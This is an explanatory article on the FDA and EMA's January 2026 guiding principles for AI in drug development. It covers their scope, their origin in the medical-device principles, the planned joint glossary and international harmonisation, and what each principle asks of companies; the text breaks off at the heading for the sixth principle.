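# The FDA and EMA's ten guiding principles for AI in drug development

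## What did the FDA and EMA publish in January 2026?

*Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026) is a short joint statement by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the bodies that evaluate medicines for the United States and the European Union. The agencies released it on 14 January 2026, after what the FDA (2026), in a notice to foreign colleagues, called several months of collaboration. It concerns artificial intelligence (AI) that companies use to produce or analyse evidence about a medicine, from laboratory tests to the monitoring of side effects in patients. The whole text runs to two pages and about 700 words. Ten principles take up a little under half of it, each with a title and one or two sentences of explanation. In order, they call for:

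1. AI that fits ethical and human-centred values
2. validation and oversight in proportion to the risk
3. compliance with the relevant standards
4. a well-defined context of use
5. experts from several disciplines
6. documented data, with privacy protected
7. good practice in designing and building models
8. testing of the complete system, including the people who use it
9. monitoring for as long as the AI is in use
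10. plain-language information for users and patients

"Context of use", in the fourth principle, means the specific role and scope of an AI model in answering a particular question.

The rest is an introduction explaining the agencies' aims. They expect AI to promote innovation, bring medicines to market sooner, strengthen regulation and the detection of side effects, and reduce animal testing by better predicting toxicity and efficacy in humans. Their stated purpose is to "inform, enhance, and promote" the use of AI for generating evidence. But they say AI must reinforce the existing requirement that every medicine have demonstrated quality, efficacy and safety, with benefits that outweigh the risks.

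The document is also partly an agenda for regulators, which helps explain why it gives companies so little instruction. The agencies describe the principles as a foundation for good practice that others have yet to develop. They would like to work with other regulators and standards organisations on research, educational tools, international harmonisation and consensus standards.

The text does not name its intended readers, but in its announcement the EMA called the principles relevant to those developing medicines and to companies that apply for or hold a marketing authorisation, the EU's permission to sell a medicine. The principles are not legally binding, and on its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* the FDA describes them as principles that industry and product developers "can consider". In *Model Behavior*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff counts contract research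 and manufacturing organisations and software and data vendors among those affected. This wider group is realistic, since drug companies buy in much of this work. Large companies may find little in the text that surprises them. In *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Joe Franklin, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, says the text affirms many of the considerations companies are already building into their AI governance.

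### The two agencies and the path of a medicine

The FDA is the federal agency that decides whether a medicine may be sold in the United States. Two of its centres worked on the principles. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) handles most drugs, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) handles vaccines, blood products, gene therapies and other biological products.

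Unlike the FDA, the EMA recommends for or against authorising a medicine, and the European Commission then takes the legal decision. The EMA's scientific committees, whose members come largely from the EU's national medicines agencies, evaluate the applications. In 2025 the EMA recommended 104 human medicines for authorisation, according to figures that ESWI, a European scientific group on influenza, took from the agency's annual report. Of these, 38 had an active substance that the EU had never authorised before. The national agencies keep other important tasks, including much of the supervision of clinical trials.

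In the nonclinical phase, a developer first tests a new medicine in the laboratory and usually in animals, to learn how the body handles it and at what dose it does harm. The developer then asks for permission to begin trials in humans, in the United States through an investigational new drug application. Early trials mainly test safety and dose in small groups, and later ones compare the medicine with a placebo or an existing treatment in larger groups. If the results are good enough, the company submits them all in an application for marketing. The company develops its manufacturing process during the trials, because it has to show that it can make every batch to the same specification. In the post-marketing phase, after approval, companies must keep collecting and reporting side effects, because some are so rare that they appear only once many thousands of patients take the medicine. This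 work is called pharmacovigilance. In its guidance on AI, the FDA uses "sponsor" broadly to mean whoever takes responsibility for a trial, an application or a marketed medicine.

Each phase has its own "good practice" rules: good laboratory practice for nonclinical safety studies, good clinical practice for trials, good manufacturing practice for factories, and good pharmacovigilance practice for safety monitoring. They are collectively called GxP, where the x stands for the word that varies. The rules differ in detail, but under all of them people must follow written procedures and keep records that let an inspector reconstruct what they did, and somebody identifiable must answer for the result. A drug factory, for example, needs a quality control unit that is ultimately responsible for the quality of the finished product. The FDA's draft guidance for industry, *Considerations for the Use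 of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), notes in a footnote that this duty remains when a manufacturer brings AI into production. The third and sixth principles refer to GxP by name.

### AI in each phase

Chemical impurities in a drug can damage DNA, and testing every one in the laboratory is slow. An international guideline, ICH M7, therefore lets companies predict from an impurity's chemical structure whether it is likely to cause mutations. The EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026), a yearly survey of AI in European medicines regulation, describes how companies run a statistical model, which may use machine learning, alongside a system of expert-written rules. The regulator's assessors then weigh both predictions with the other evidence. This nonclinical use is established in regulation.

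In the clinical phase, AI can read biopsy slides. Trials of medicines for MASH, a liver disease, depend on how pathologists grade the damage in tissue samples. A tool called AIM-NASH analyses scans of those samples and helps the supervising pathologist determine how severe the disease is. In March 2025 the EMA's committee for human medicines accepted evidence from trials that use the tool in this way. On its web page *Artificial intelligence*, the agency calls this a first for AI.

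The FDA's draft guidance gives a hypothetical example of AI in manufacturing. A company sells an injectable drug in multi-dose vials, and each vial must contain the right volume. The company proposes using a camera system with an AI model to check the fill level of every vial, while staff still independently measure a sample from each batch. In a 2024 survey, companies told the EMA about a similar use of AI, automated visual inspection.

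After a drug goes on the market, doctors, patients and others submit large numbers of side-effect reports. Someone has to extract the facts from each report, translate it if necessary, code the reaction using a standard medical dictionary, write a short narrative of the case and submit it for medical review. In 2025, companies told the EMA they were using or exploring AI for all of these steps. Some of this work is sorting, but a model that drafts the narrative also writes part of the safety record.

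### How common the use is

The FDA received one submission with AI components in 2016 and three in 2018. It received 132 in 2021 and 170 in 2022, as Eglovitch (2023) reported from an industry meeting in *FDA sees rapid uptick in drug and biologic submissions with AI/ML components*. CDER counts more than 500 from 2016 to 2023. In 2024, applications to begin human trials alone accounted for 248, an FDA official told a workshop that Eglovitch (2025) covered in *FDA officials*, and CDER's total since 2016 had by then passed 1,000.

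Mark Abdoo, the FDA's associate commissioner for global policy, repeated that round number on 6 May 2026 in *Remarks for Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS) Annual Meeting Plenary*, citing "over 1000 submissions that include AI components" at CDER and CBER together. A colleague used it again in June. The figure is best read as a minimum, because at the 2024 pace more than 150 further submissions would have arrived between October and June. The FDA's public numbers are not entirely consistent. *Methodological and regulatory considerations for causal AI in drug development* (Lee, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which has FDA staff among its authors, gives more than 800 for CDER since 2016. The paper appeared four months after the higher figure but probably used an older tally.

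These numbers measure less than they seem to. For the years up to 2021, the analysts searched submissions for terms such as "machine learning", which finds mentions of AI but doesn't show how much depended on it. A submission in which a model chose the patients counts the same as one in which a model tidied some data, and a single medicine can generate several submissions. The count also misses AI that sponsors don't have to report. The FDA notes in its draft guidance that companies generally keep their pharmacovigilance procedures on file and show them to inspectors on request, so much of the AI that handles side-effect reports would not appear in the total. This may be one reason why the clinical phase accounts for so much of it.

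Cancer medicines made up the largest share of the 2021 submissions (27%), followed by psychiatry (15%) and gastroenterology (12%). Little information about individual submissions is available to outsiders. In June 2026, an audience heard Anindita Saha of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence answer a question about whether the agency would publish information on the 1,000 submissions. Saha said that some of it is confidential and proprietary and that the agency is looking for the best way to share the rest (Eglovitch, 2026, in *DIA*). The EMA's observatory report gives no comparable total. It lists the uses that companies have raised in meetings and formal procedures, with most of the tools marked "Confidential", and the EMA does not claim that the list is complete.

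### What falls within the scope

The principles define AI by its purpose, as "system-level technologies used to generate or analyse evidence" at any point in the drug product life cycle, including the nonclinical, clinical, manufacturing and post-marketing phases. The FDA's draft guidance of a year earlier uses a definition from US statute based on what the technology does. It describes AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

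A definition by purpose will not go out of date when methods change. Taken literally, though, it covers too much, because the ordinary statistical software that calculates a trial's result also analyses evidence, and hardly anyone would call it AI. This could matter in practice for the mutation-prediction method. Its statistical half may be machine learning, but the other half consists of rules that experts wrote, and the definition does not settle whether those rules count. The agencies do not explain "system-level", so the term does not help much. It may point to the eighth principle, under which a performance assessment covers the complete system, including the people who work with the AI. According to the EMA's notes of a meeting with industry, the two agencies are working on a common AI glossary, which could close some of these gaps.

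A larger uncertainty is whether the principles cover drug discovery, the search for a promising molecule before formal testing begins. The FDA's draft guidance names the same four phases. In a footnote, the agency explains that the life cycle generally includes discovery too, but that it leaves discovery out of the term because the guidance doesn't cover AI for that purpose. The joint principles use the same phrase and name the same four phases without the footnote, and the word "including" leaves room for other phases.

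The EMA's statements suggest a wider scope. Its announcement describes the principles as guidance for a medicine's whole life, from "early research" to safety monitoring. Its 2024 reflection paper, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle*, had already covered everything from drug discovery to the period after authorisation, and its observatory report classifies discovery under pre-clinical development. The FDA has also included discovery in some of its work on AI. Its 2023 discussion paper covered the subject, as Drug Discovery News points out, and so did its count of AI submissions. *Global regulators set out principles for safe AI across the medicines lifecycle*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, described the scope of the principles as running "from discovery to manufacturing".

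The word "evidence" suggests one way to decide which uses of AI the principles cover. If a model only suggests a molecule, later experiments provide the proof, and a regulator has little reason to care how the company found the molecule. The model's output becomes evidence once the company cites it in support of its application. Amira Guirguis, chief scientist at the Royal Pharmaceutical Society, made the same distinction in the journal's article, between AI that supports research and AI that a company relies on in its formal submission. This reading is sensible, but the agencies have not adopted it in the text, and some tools fall into both categories. One that a company discussed with the EMA in 2025 infers which molecular pathways matter in a disease, which is a discovery task, but it might also help explain how a drug works and predict its toxicity. If a developer waits until the second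 use to start documenting such a model, the training records may no longer exist.

Purely operational uses raise a similar problem. The FDA's draft guidance excludes AI that only makes a company's work more efficient, such as AI used for internal workflows, resource allocation or drafting a regulatory submission, as long as it doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The joint principles contain no such exclusion. Companies have told the EMA that they use or are exploring generative AI to help draft submissions, and that they use machine learning to predict which trial sites will enrol patients fastest. Neither use obviously generates or analyses evidence, but a drafting tool that misstates a trial result puts false evidence before the regulator, and the choice of sites influences which patients enter the trial. The FDA's exclusion would not apply in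 either case, because it depends on the effects of the use. Whether the joint principles cover these cases depends on how broadly one reads "generate or analyse".

The EMA states on its web page and in its observatory report that the principles apply to both human and veterinary medicines. For the US, this has to be inferred from a footnote to the principles, where the agencies define "drug" by reference to US and EU law. In US law the word covers medicines for animals, as the FDA explained in its 2025 draft. The FDA's Center for Veterinary Medicine helped prepare that draft, but the FDA credits only officials from CDER and CBER for the principles, and it did not mention veterinary medicines in its notice of 14 January.

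## Where did the principles come from, and what joint work follows?

The ten principles for drugs grew out of ten for medical devices. On 27 October 2021, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guiding principles for devices that use machine learning, such as software that looks for signs of disease in a scan. The EMA did not sign them. In the MHRA's edition, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), the three regulators described the principles as a foundation for a "good machine learning practice" that others would help to develop. They named the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which device regulators coordinate their rules, as one body that could continue the work.

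The forum issued its own version, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (IMDRF, 2025), in January 2025. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, called the two lists "practically identical". The ten subjects are nearly the same, but the IMDRF expanded many of the explanations. It added the device's intended use and clinical context of use to the first principle, and the ethical use of patient data to the second. It also asked for external validation, meaning tests on data from outside the development project, in proportion to the risk. In a new introductory passage on generative AI, the IMDRF warned that building a device on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained, could bring risks of its own and make performance harder to demonstrate. The drug principles, published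 a year later, do not mention generative AI.

### Two separate efforts on medicines

While the device regulators worked on their list, the EMA and FDA were each preparing papers on AI in medicines. The idea for the EMA's paper came from a steering group on big data that the EMA ran with the national agencies. According to slides by Gabriel Westman of the Swedish Medical Products Agency, the idea's supporters sought a mandate from the EMA's committees in 2021, and a drafting group began work in May 2022 on a high-level document meant to support a later guideline. The EMA published it in 2024 as the reflection paper.

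The FDA published its discussion paper in 2023 and draft guidance in January 2025. At the June 2026 conference that Eglovitch covered, Saha said the agency had used steering committees, workshops and discussion papers to collect feedback on its ideas before writing the guidance.

The Pharmaceutical Journal traces the joint principles to a bilateral meeting in April 2024. That November, *US FDA Heading In ‘The Same Direction’ As EMA On AI* (Slawther, 2024) reported that the agencies' views on AI in drug development were converging. Health Policy Watch describes the principles as the end of a two-year process to reduce differences between EU and US regulation that had become a significant barrier to digital innovation in the industry. The FDA's notice mentions only several months of collaboration. Both accounts can be right if the agencies first compared their positions and then wrote the text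 in 2025.

On 7 November 2025, the EMA told industry associations that it was working with the FDA on principles and terminology. The aim was to "support potential future regulatory alignment", according to the EMA's notes of the meeting (EMA, 2025). On 20 and 21 November, the EMA and the Heads of Medicines Agencies (HMA), the network of national regulators, held a public workshop in the EU. Thousands of people attended in person or online. A senior assessor at Germany's medicines agency and an FDA official who works on AI policy gave a talk there on international convergence. The law firm White & Case reports in *New bilateral AI collaboration between the EMA and FDA* that they outlined two joint products, the principles and a glossary of AI terms, and that the agencies used the device principles to "kick-start" their discussions.

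Fifteen representatives of the European medicines regulatory network supported the drafting on the EU side, according to notes of a February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). Joerg Zinserling, the German official who gave industry that figure, had also helped draft the reflection paper, so some of the earlier experience carried over. In the US, officials from the FDA's drug and biologics centres worked on the new list, whereas the Digital Health Center of Excellence, part of the agency's device centre, had led on the 2021 list.

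The introduction borrows from the 2021 device list. In both texts, the regulators say the principles will "lay the foundation" for good practice and "help cultivate future growth in this rapidly progressing field", and end by hoping that this "initial collaborative work" will inform wider international engagement. The areas of collaboration for other regulators and standards organisations also come from the 2021 text, in the same order. The IMDRF had cut or reworded several of these sentences in its 2025 version, so the drafters probably worked from the older text, although White & Case cites the newer one.

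### What changed between the two lists

Five of the ten drug principles have a clear predecessor among the device principles. The table gives the nearest drug principle for each device principle on the 2021 list.

| Device principle (2021) | Nearest drug principle (2026) | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Multidisciplinary expertise | 5. Multidisciplinary expertise | Experts must understand the context of use, where the device list refers to clinical workflow |
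| 2. Good software engineering and security | 7. Model design and development practices | Cybersecurity moves to the third principle, on standards |
| 3. Participants and data representative of patients | None | Only general terms remain, such as "fit-for-use" data and "generalisability" |
| 4. Training data independent of test data | None | The eighth principle asks for "appropriately designed" testing |
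| 5. Best available reference datasets | None | No equivalent |
| 6. Model design suited to the data and intended use | 7. Model design and development practices | Overfitting is no longer named as a risk |
| 7. Performance of the human-AI team | 8. Risk-based performance assessment | Human-AI interaction becomes part of assessing the complete system |
| 8. Testing in clinically relevant conditions | 8. Risk-based performance assessment | The context of use replaces clinical conditions |
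| 9. Clear, essential information for users | 10. Clear, essential information | Plain language is new, and performance in subgroups is gone |
| 10. Monitoring and management of retraining risks | 9. Life cycle management | Quality management systems are new, and retraining is gone |

The biggest omissions concern data. In 2021 the regulators wanted the data to represent the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, in order to manage bias and find the circumstances in which a model performs worse. The joint drug principles do not use the word "bias" or refer to subgroups of patients.

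The drug principles also drop the device regulators' rule on independent test data. The rule guards against a common error, in which scans from one patient end up in both the training set and the test set. The model can then do well by recognising the patient, so its score overstates how well it will perform on new people. The device regulators asked developers to look for hidden links between the two sets, including shared hospitals and shared methods of data collection.

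How much this matters depends on the use. A model that grades biopsies might work less well for some patients, a risk that doesn't arise for a camera that checks the fill level of vials, and a developer who read only the joint principles would find no warning of it. The general wording on fit-for-use data and proper testing could cover both points, and each agency addresses them in its own longer paper. Still, these were among the most concrete instructions in the device list, and the drug list has nothing as specific. The agencies do not explain in the text why they left them out.

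The five titles without a predecessor are human-centric design, the risk-based approach, adherence to standards, context of use, and data governance and documentation. Some of their content is older. The 2021 device list already included "methodical risk management" and data whose authenticity and integrity the developer could ensure. The IMDRF version added traceability and confidentiality. In the drug list, risk is a principle of its own and also part of the eighth and ninth principles, so a developer should scale validation, oversight and monitoring to the model's risk.

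In the ten principles, context of use replaces the intended use found in the device lists. A device's intended use describes what the product is for, and it applies to every customer who buys it. One model can have several contexts of use, and evidence that it works in one does not automatically apply to another. Context of use is an established idea in drug regulation, and the FDA built its 2025 draft guidance around it.

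Ethics is a newer subject in the joint principles. The 2021 list did not mention it, and the IMDRF referred only to the ethical use of patient data. The joint principles begin with ethics and apply it to the development and use of AI in general. The principle on standards also includes ethical standards, along with legal, technical and scientific standards and the GxP rules. The 2021 list did not mention privacy either, which the joint principles include under data governance.

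White & Case reads the first principle as a shift towards "ethics and values, not just technical validation", which fits the comparison. It also describes the requirements on data traceability as a move away from "black box" AI, but this goes too far, because a company can document the origin of every record in a dataset and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. The seventh principle covers interpretability and explainability, and there the agencies ask developers only to consider them.

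The firm's third point is that life cycle management moves regulation from static products to the continuous monitoring of changing systems, but the device regulators had largely made that change already. They wanted developers to be able to monitor models in real-world use, and they addressed models that keep learning after release. The drug principle is more cautious in one respect, since it calls for "scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation" and doesn't discuss models that developers retrain during use.

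### The shared glossary

The second joint product is a glossary of AI terms. The agencies are comparing the terms they use and trying to agree on common meanings where they can. In June 2026 they were reviewing about 50 terms and expected to publish the glossary in the last quarter of the year, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting of the Network Data Steering Group, which coordinates work on data and AI across EMA and the national agencies.

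The glossary does not seem to have appeared by mid-November. The FDA's main AI page, updated on 16 November, refers readers to the agency's own *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, an educational resource (FDA, 2026). The EMA reorganised its AI pages on 11 November. The update log on its *Multi-annual artificial intelligence workplan* page does not mention a glossary, but the log leaves out changes to linked documents. The agencies' own schedule gives them until the end of December.

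A sponsor that runs one trial in Europe and the US may have to describe the same model to both regulators. White & Case argues that common definitions would save the sponsor from "translating" its validation and governance documents between the two. If the agencies define "validation" differently, for instance, a sponsor could satisfy one and mistakenly believe it had satisfied both.

Law limits how far the agencies can agree on shared definitions. At the February meeting, Zinserling said they would seek consensus "where possible" while acknowledging differences in legal definitions. Some terms, including AI itself, are defined in legislation that neither agency can change. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that works towards explicit or implicit objectives, while the US statute refers to objectives that humans define. The two definitions overlap a great deal, but a glossary that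 merged them would match neither law. For such terms, the agencies can print the definitions side by side and explain the difference. They have more freedom with technical terms such as "data drift", where no statute restricts them.

A change in US terminology has since made the task more awkward. On 29 September 2026 the US president signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The FDA has done so in new public documents since 16 November, according to its notice about the order (FDA, 2026). Its earlier documents, including the joint principles, remain in effect as written, and the FDA will change the wording when it next revises them substantively.

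The notice does not address documents that the FDA publishes jointly with a foreign regulator. A glossary published now would be a new public document for the FDA, while the EMA still uses "AI", as EU law does. The meaning would not change, because the order defines the new term by reference to the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. One extra entry could explain the difference, but the agencies now officially use different terms for the basic subject of a glossary meant to give them a shared vocabulary.

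### Cooperation on safety monitoring and manufacturing

The two agencies also cooperate on particular uses of AI. Since 2004 they have organised much of their regular contact in "clusters", standing groups of specialists on subjects such as vaccines or biosimilars. EMA describes in its observatory report a cluster on AI in pharmacovigilance that was already active in 2025. It covers human medicines, and Health Canada and Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) attend as observers. White & Case writes that there was no cluster for AI before the new collaboration, which is true only of AI as a whole.

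Pharmacovigilance is a sensible place to start because companies and regulators process the same side-effect reports in many of the same ways, so both can use similar tools. The EMA's notes from February list several tools that European regulators are exploring for their own work, including one that screens medical literature for individual cases and another that sorts serious reports by priority. A regulator that has tested such a tool should be better able to judge one that a company uses. So far the EMA has reported who takes part in the cluster but little about its results.

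In manufacturing, an EMA group on quality and innovation works with the FDA's Emerging Technology Team and CBER on developing guidance and, when relevant, on meetings with applicants. This work deals more directly with actual products than the principles do, because a company with a new production method can put its questions to both agencies.

### Other countries and the search for wider agreement

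At the February meeting, company representatives praised the joint principles but asked the EMA and FDA to include more countries in the collaboration and to explain their long-term plans for international harmonisation. The EMA's notes record no direct answer, though Zinserling had said earlier that the two agencies would keep looking for opportunities to converge.

The UK helped write the device principles but is not a party to the ones for drugs. An MHRA spokesperson told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the agency's own approach is "closely aligned" with the direction of the EMA and FDA. The spokesperson said the MHRA also judges a model against its intended context of use, and considers documentation, validation and clear accountability essential. Guirguis, of the Royal Pharmaceutical Society, said existing UK rules already contain many of the same expectations, but she saw a benefit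 in formal alignment, especially for medicines that companies intend to sell in more than one country.

Canada's position is similar, since Health Canada was the third author of the device list and now observes the pharmacovigilance cluster. Japan's PMDA also observes the cluster. Neither writing the device list nor observing the cluster commits a regulator to the principles.

The widest discussions take place in the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA), which brings together the heads of medicines regulators. Its members held four regulatory forums in 2025. Most of them covered AI, including guiding principles for good AI practice in medicines development. A steering committee on AI compared practical projects, such as a chatbot that gives a first response on clinical trial applications and a tool that helps assess the quality of generic drugs.

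In October 2025 the EMA hosted ICMRA's annual summit, where members recognised a need to move towards globally agreed principles for the ethical use of AI in medicines regulation. The session dealt with AI in regulatory processes, so those principles might mainly govern regulators' own use of AI. The joint FDA-EMA principles concern the evidence behind medicines, and ICMRA members could agree on one subject without settling the other. More recent discussions have concentrated on pharmacovigilance, according to the EMA's notes of a June meeting with industry (EMA, 2026).

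A guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) would carry more weight. In the ICH, regulators and the drug industry agree on common technical requirements, which the regulators then apply in their own jurisdictions. One example is ICH M7, the guideline on mutation-causing impurities. At the June meeting, industry representatives asked for harmonisation through the ICH and its veterinary counterpart, VICH, and suggested that it cover principles, terminology, risk assessment and validation. Veterinary companies planned to raise AI at the VICH steering committee in November.

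The Network Data Steering Group discussed the idea two weeks later. Its minutes record that proposals for an ICH guideline on AI are emerging but that European guidance "remains the 1st priority". The ICH does not appear to be treating a guideline as urgent either. Its Assembly met in Rio de Janeiro on 2 and 3 June, and the summary by the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026), mentions no AI guideline. The summary does mention a planned roadmap with a new process for choosing topics, which may affect when the ICH takes up AI. The next Assembly was due to meet in Prague on 17 and 18 November.

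The EU's order of priorities has an obvious drawback. If the EMA and FDA each finish detailed guidance first, companies will have to follow two sets of rules, and the ICH will later have to reconcile texts that both agencies have reasons to defend. To limit this risk, participants at the June meeting with industry stressed that EU guidance on clinical development should align with the FDA's draft and with ICH M15, a guideline on the use of models in drug development.

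But waiting for the ICH could leave companies without detailed advice for years, and the device principles show that a small group of regulators can go first. Three regulators wrote them in 2021, and the IMDRF adopted its version a little over three years later. In April 2026 it released a draft of more than 30 pages, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). The appendices link the ten principles to stages of a device's life and give examples of evaluation metrics. It therefore took about four and a half years to get from the first principles to a draft of detailed international guidance. At the same pace, an equivalent draft for medicines would arrive around the middle of 2030.

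## What does each principle ask for?

A company applying the ten principles has to begin with the fourth, on context of use. Until it has settled what a model will do and which question the model will help answer, it can't judge how much harm a wrong output could cause, so it can't decide how much testing is enough. It also can't choose a suitable measure of performance, select data or know what to tell users. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026), a paper on models that predict how individual patients would fare in a trial, similarly interprets the FDA and EMA documents as endorsing no particular application but giving developers a vocabulary and a process for working out what evidence a given use requires, starting with a precise context of use.

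The FDA's draft guidance gives a hypothetical example. Drug A, which is still in development, can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after the dose. The sponsor now proposes using an AI model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and sending low-risk participants home. The model alone would decide who goes home. If a doctor decided and used the model's prediction only as a second opinion, the context of use would be different even if the software were identical. The sponsor would then have to test how well the doctor and the model perform together.

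### 1. Human-centric by design

The FDA and EMA want the development and use of AI to "align with ethical and human-centric values". They do not list any values under this principle, but some appear in others: oversight in the second, privacy in the sixth, and transparency, reliability, robustness and patient safety in the seventh. Accountability, fairness and non-discrimination do not appear in any of the ten.

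The EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) is more specific. It names seven ethical principles, which come from an expert group that the European Commission set up:

- human control and supervision of the system
- safety and technical reliability
- protection of privacy and sound management of data
- openness about how the system works
- accountability for its effects
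- benefit to society and the environment
- fair treatment of different groups, without discrimination

The joint principles cover at least part of the first four. They leave out the last three, unless the hoped-for reduction in animal testing mentioned in the introduction counts as a form of societal well-being.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) drew up another list of principles in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025). Its working group compared them with those of nine jurisdictions and international organisations under eleven headings, including fairness and equity, accountability, and explainability (reproduced in CIOMS's slides, *AI in pharmacovigilance*). A company therefore has several lists to choose from, and the FDA and EMA do not say which one they mean.

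A company could start with the two practical steps in the EMA's paper. One is to do a systematic impact analysis early in planning. The other, for tools that deal directly with users or patients, is to include those people's own reports of outcomes and experience in the evaluation. For Drug A, the sponsor might ask earlier participants what going home would have meant for them. Some may live alone or two hours from the hospital, which a model trained on blood results would not account for.

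The sponsor would also have to decide what role people play. RAPS's *International group proposes best practices for AI* quotes the CIOMS report on two forms of human oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person and a machine interact to reach the decision. With a "human on the loop", the machine produces a result alone and a person checks it. In the FDA's description of the case, Drug A's sponsor proposes neither. If an ethical review led it to add a doctor's check, the context of use would change and the sponsor would have to reassess the risk. The principles therefore affect one another, and a company should expect to work through them more than once.

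The words "by design" appear only in the first principle's title. In device regulation, human-centred design is a working method. MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), which the FDA and Health Canada co-wrote, describes it as an iterative process that addresses the whole user experience and involves the relevant parties throughout. To show that it follows the first principle, a company could keep a record of that process, including what it changed after listening to patients and trial staff.

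### 2. Risk-based approach

Validation, risk mitigation and oversight should be "proportionate", given the context of use and the model risk. Model risk combines how much a decision relies on the model's output with how serious a wrong decision would be. A company would need a written risk assessment and a plan that explains why the amount of testing and supervision matches the risk.

### 3. Adherence to standards

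The FDA and EMA list six kinds of standards (legal, ethical, technical, scientific, cybersecurity and regulatory), including GxP, but do not name any specific standard. Most of the examples below come from the references in the FDA's draft guidance and the EMA's reflection paper.

| Kind of standard | Example | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, EU | General Data Protection Regulation | Personal data, including any that a model retains |
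| Legal, US | 21 CFR parts 50, 56 and 312 | Informed consent, ethics review and trials of unapproved drugs |
| Cybersecurity | EU Cybersecurity Act | Security certification for digital products and services |
| Technical | ISO/IEC 22989 | AI concepts and terminology |
| Scientific | ICH M15 | Planning, evaluating and documenting models used as evidence |
| GxP, nonclinical | OECD advisory documents 17 and 22 | Computerised systems and data integrity in laboratories |
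| GxP, clinical | ICH E6(R3) | Conduct of trials and their records |
| GxP, manufacturing | 21 CFR part 211 and ICH Q9 | Quality control and the management of quality risks |
| GxP, safety monitoring | EU good pharmacovigilance practices | Side-effect reports and the detection of new risks |

Several of these standards were not written for AI. *Mechanistic Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Drug Therapy* says this of ICH M15, which regulators adopted in January 2026. A company has to work out how it applies to a neural network. The standards also change. The latest edition of the good clinical practice guideline, ICH (2026), dates from 16 June, five months after the joint principles. The agencies named no standards, so they have no list to update, but companies have to keep track of the changes themselves.

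The wording closely resembles a sentence in the EMA's reflection paper, which refers to "legal, ethical, technical, scientific, and regulatory standards" in the same order. The agencies added cybersecurity and dropped the beginning of the EMA's sentence, which makes the sponsor, applicant or manufacturer responsible for ensuring that every algorithm, model, dataset and data processing pipeline complies. In the joint version, "AI technologies" adhere to standards. Software can't be responsible for anything, so the duty must still fall on the company, but the joint version doesn't state this.

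The EMA also warns that its requirements may be stricter than normal practice in data science. For example, a data scientist might correct an error in a spreadsheet and overwrite the old version, but GxP requires keeping the original entry, the correction, its date and the name of the person who made it.

The agencies' other papers offer the least guidance on cybersecurity. The FDA excludes it from the scope of its draft guidance but tells sponsors in a footnote to consider it. Device makers have more guidance because the IMDRF refers them to three documents on the subject, including one on software bills of materials, which list a program's components. Drug A's sponsor could draw on these documents to check whether an outsider could alter a laboratory value on its way to the model, or replace the model file.

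To show that it follows the third principle, a company would need to list the standards it considers relevant, explain why it left out any obvious candidate, and provide evidence that it complies with each standard on the list. The company itself initially decides which standards are relevant.

### 4. Clear context of use

A model should have a well-defined context of use, which the agencies describe as its role and scope. For Drug A, the role is to sort participants into low-risk and high-risk groups, and the scope is that the decision is based only on the model's output. In its draft guidance, the FDA also asks companies to describe in detail what they will model, how they will use the output, and whether other evidence will help answer the question.

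### 5. Multidisciplinary expertise

The agencies want expertise in both the AI technology and its context of use throughout the technology's life cycle. They do not list professions. For Drug A, data scientists and software engineers would know the technology. Knowledge of the context would have to come from doctors who have treated the reaction, a laboratory specialist who knows how blood tests vary between hospitals, a statistician, and the trial staff who will act on the result. The EMA also wants every project to bring in experts in ethics and law, including data protection, at an early stage.

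The word "validation" shows why a project needs both groups. In machine learning, it often means using one set of data to choose between versions of a model before the final test. In medicines regulation, it usually means demonstrating that a method is fit for its purpose. The EMA points out the difference in its reflection paper, and the FDA avoids the first meaning by calling such data "tuning data". Yet the joint principles use "validation" twice without defining it. A data scientist working alone might take it in the first sense and report how well the model did on the tuning data, a mistake that a statistician from the drug side would probably notice. Results on tuning data usually overstate how well a model performs, because the team picked the version that did best on those data.

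"Throughout" is the more demanding part of this principle. Doctors have to help frame the question at the start. During data preparation, the laboratory specialist has to say whether results from two hospitals are comparable. Before the final test, someone with clinical authority has to set the acceptable number of missed reactions, because a team that sets it afterwards will be tempted to choose one the model meets. Once the model is in use, a fall in performance might come from the software or from a change in how hospitals treat patients, and technical and clinical staff can't easily tell which without each other's help. The EMA expects companies to manage risks until they decommission a system, by which time the people who built it may have left.

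In *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, the law firm McGuireWoods advises companies to set up a formal, cross-functional governance body. This would be a reasonable start, but a committee that only meets every three months to approve presentations would not integrate its members' expertise. Better evidence of integration would be a record of who took part in each main decision, and of cases where a specialist's objection changed the design. If a vendor supplies the model, the medical and technical experts may work for different companies, in which case the contract has to give the sponsor's doctors access to the vendor's engineers.

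### 6. Data governance and documentation

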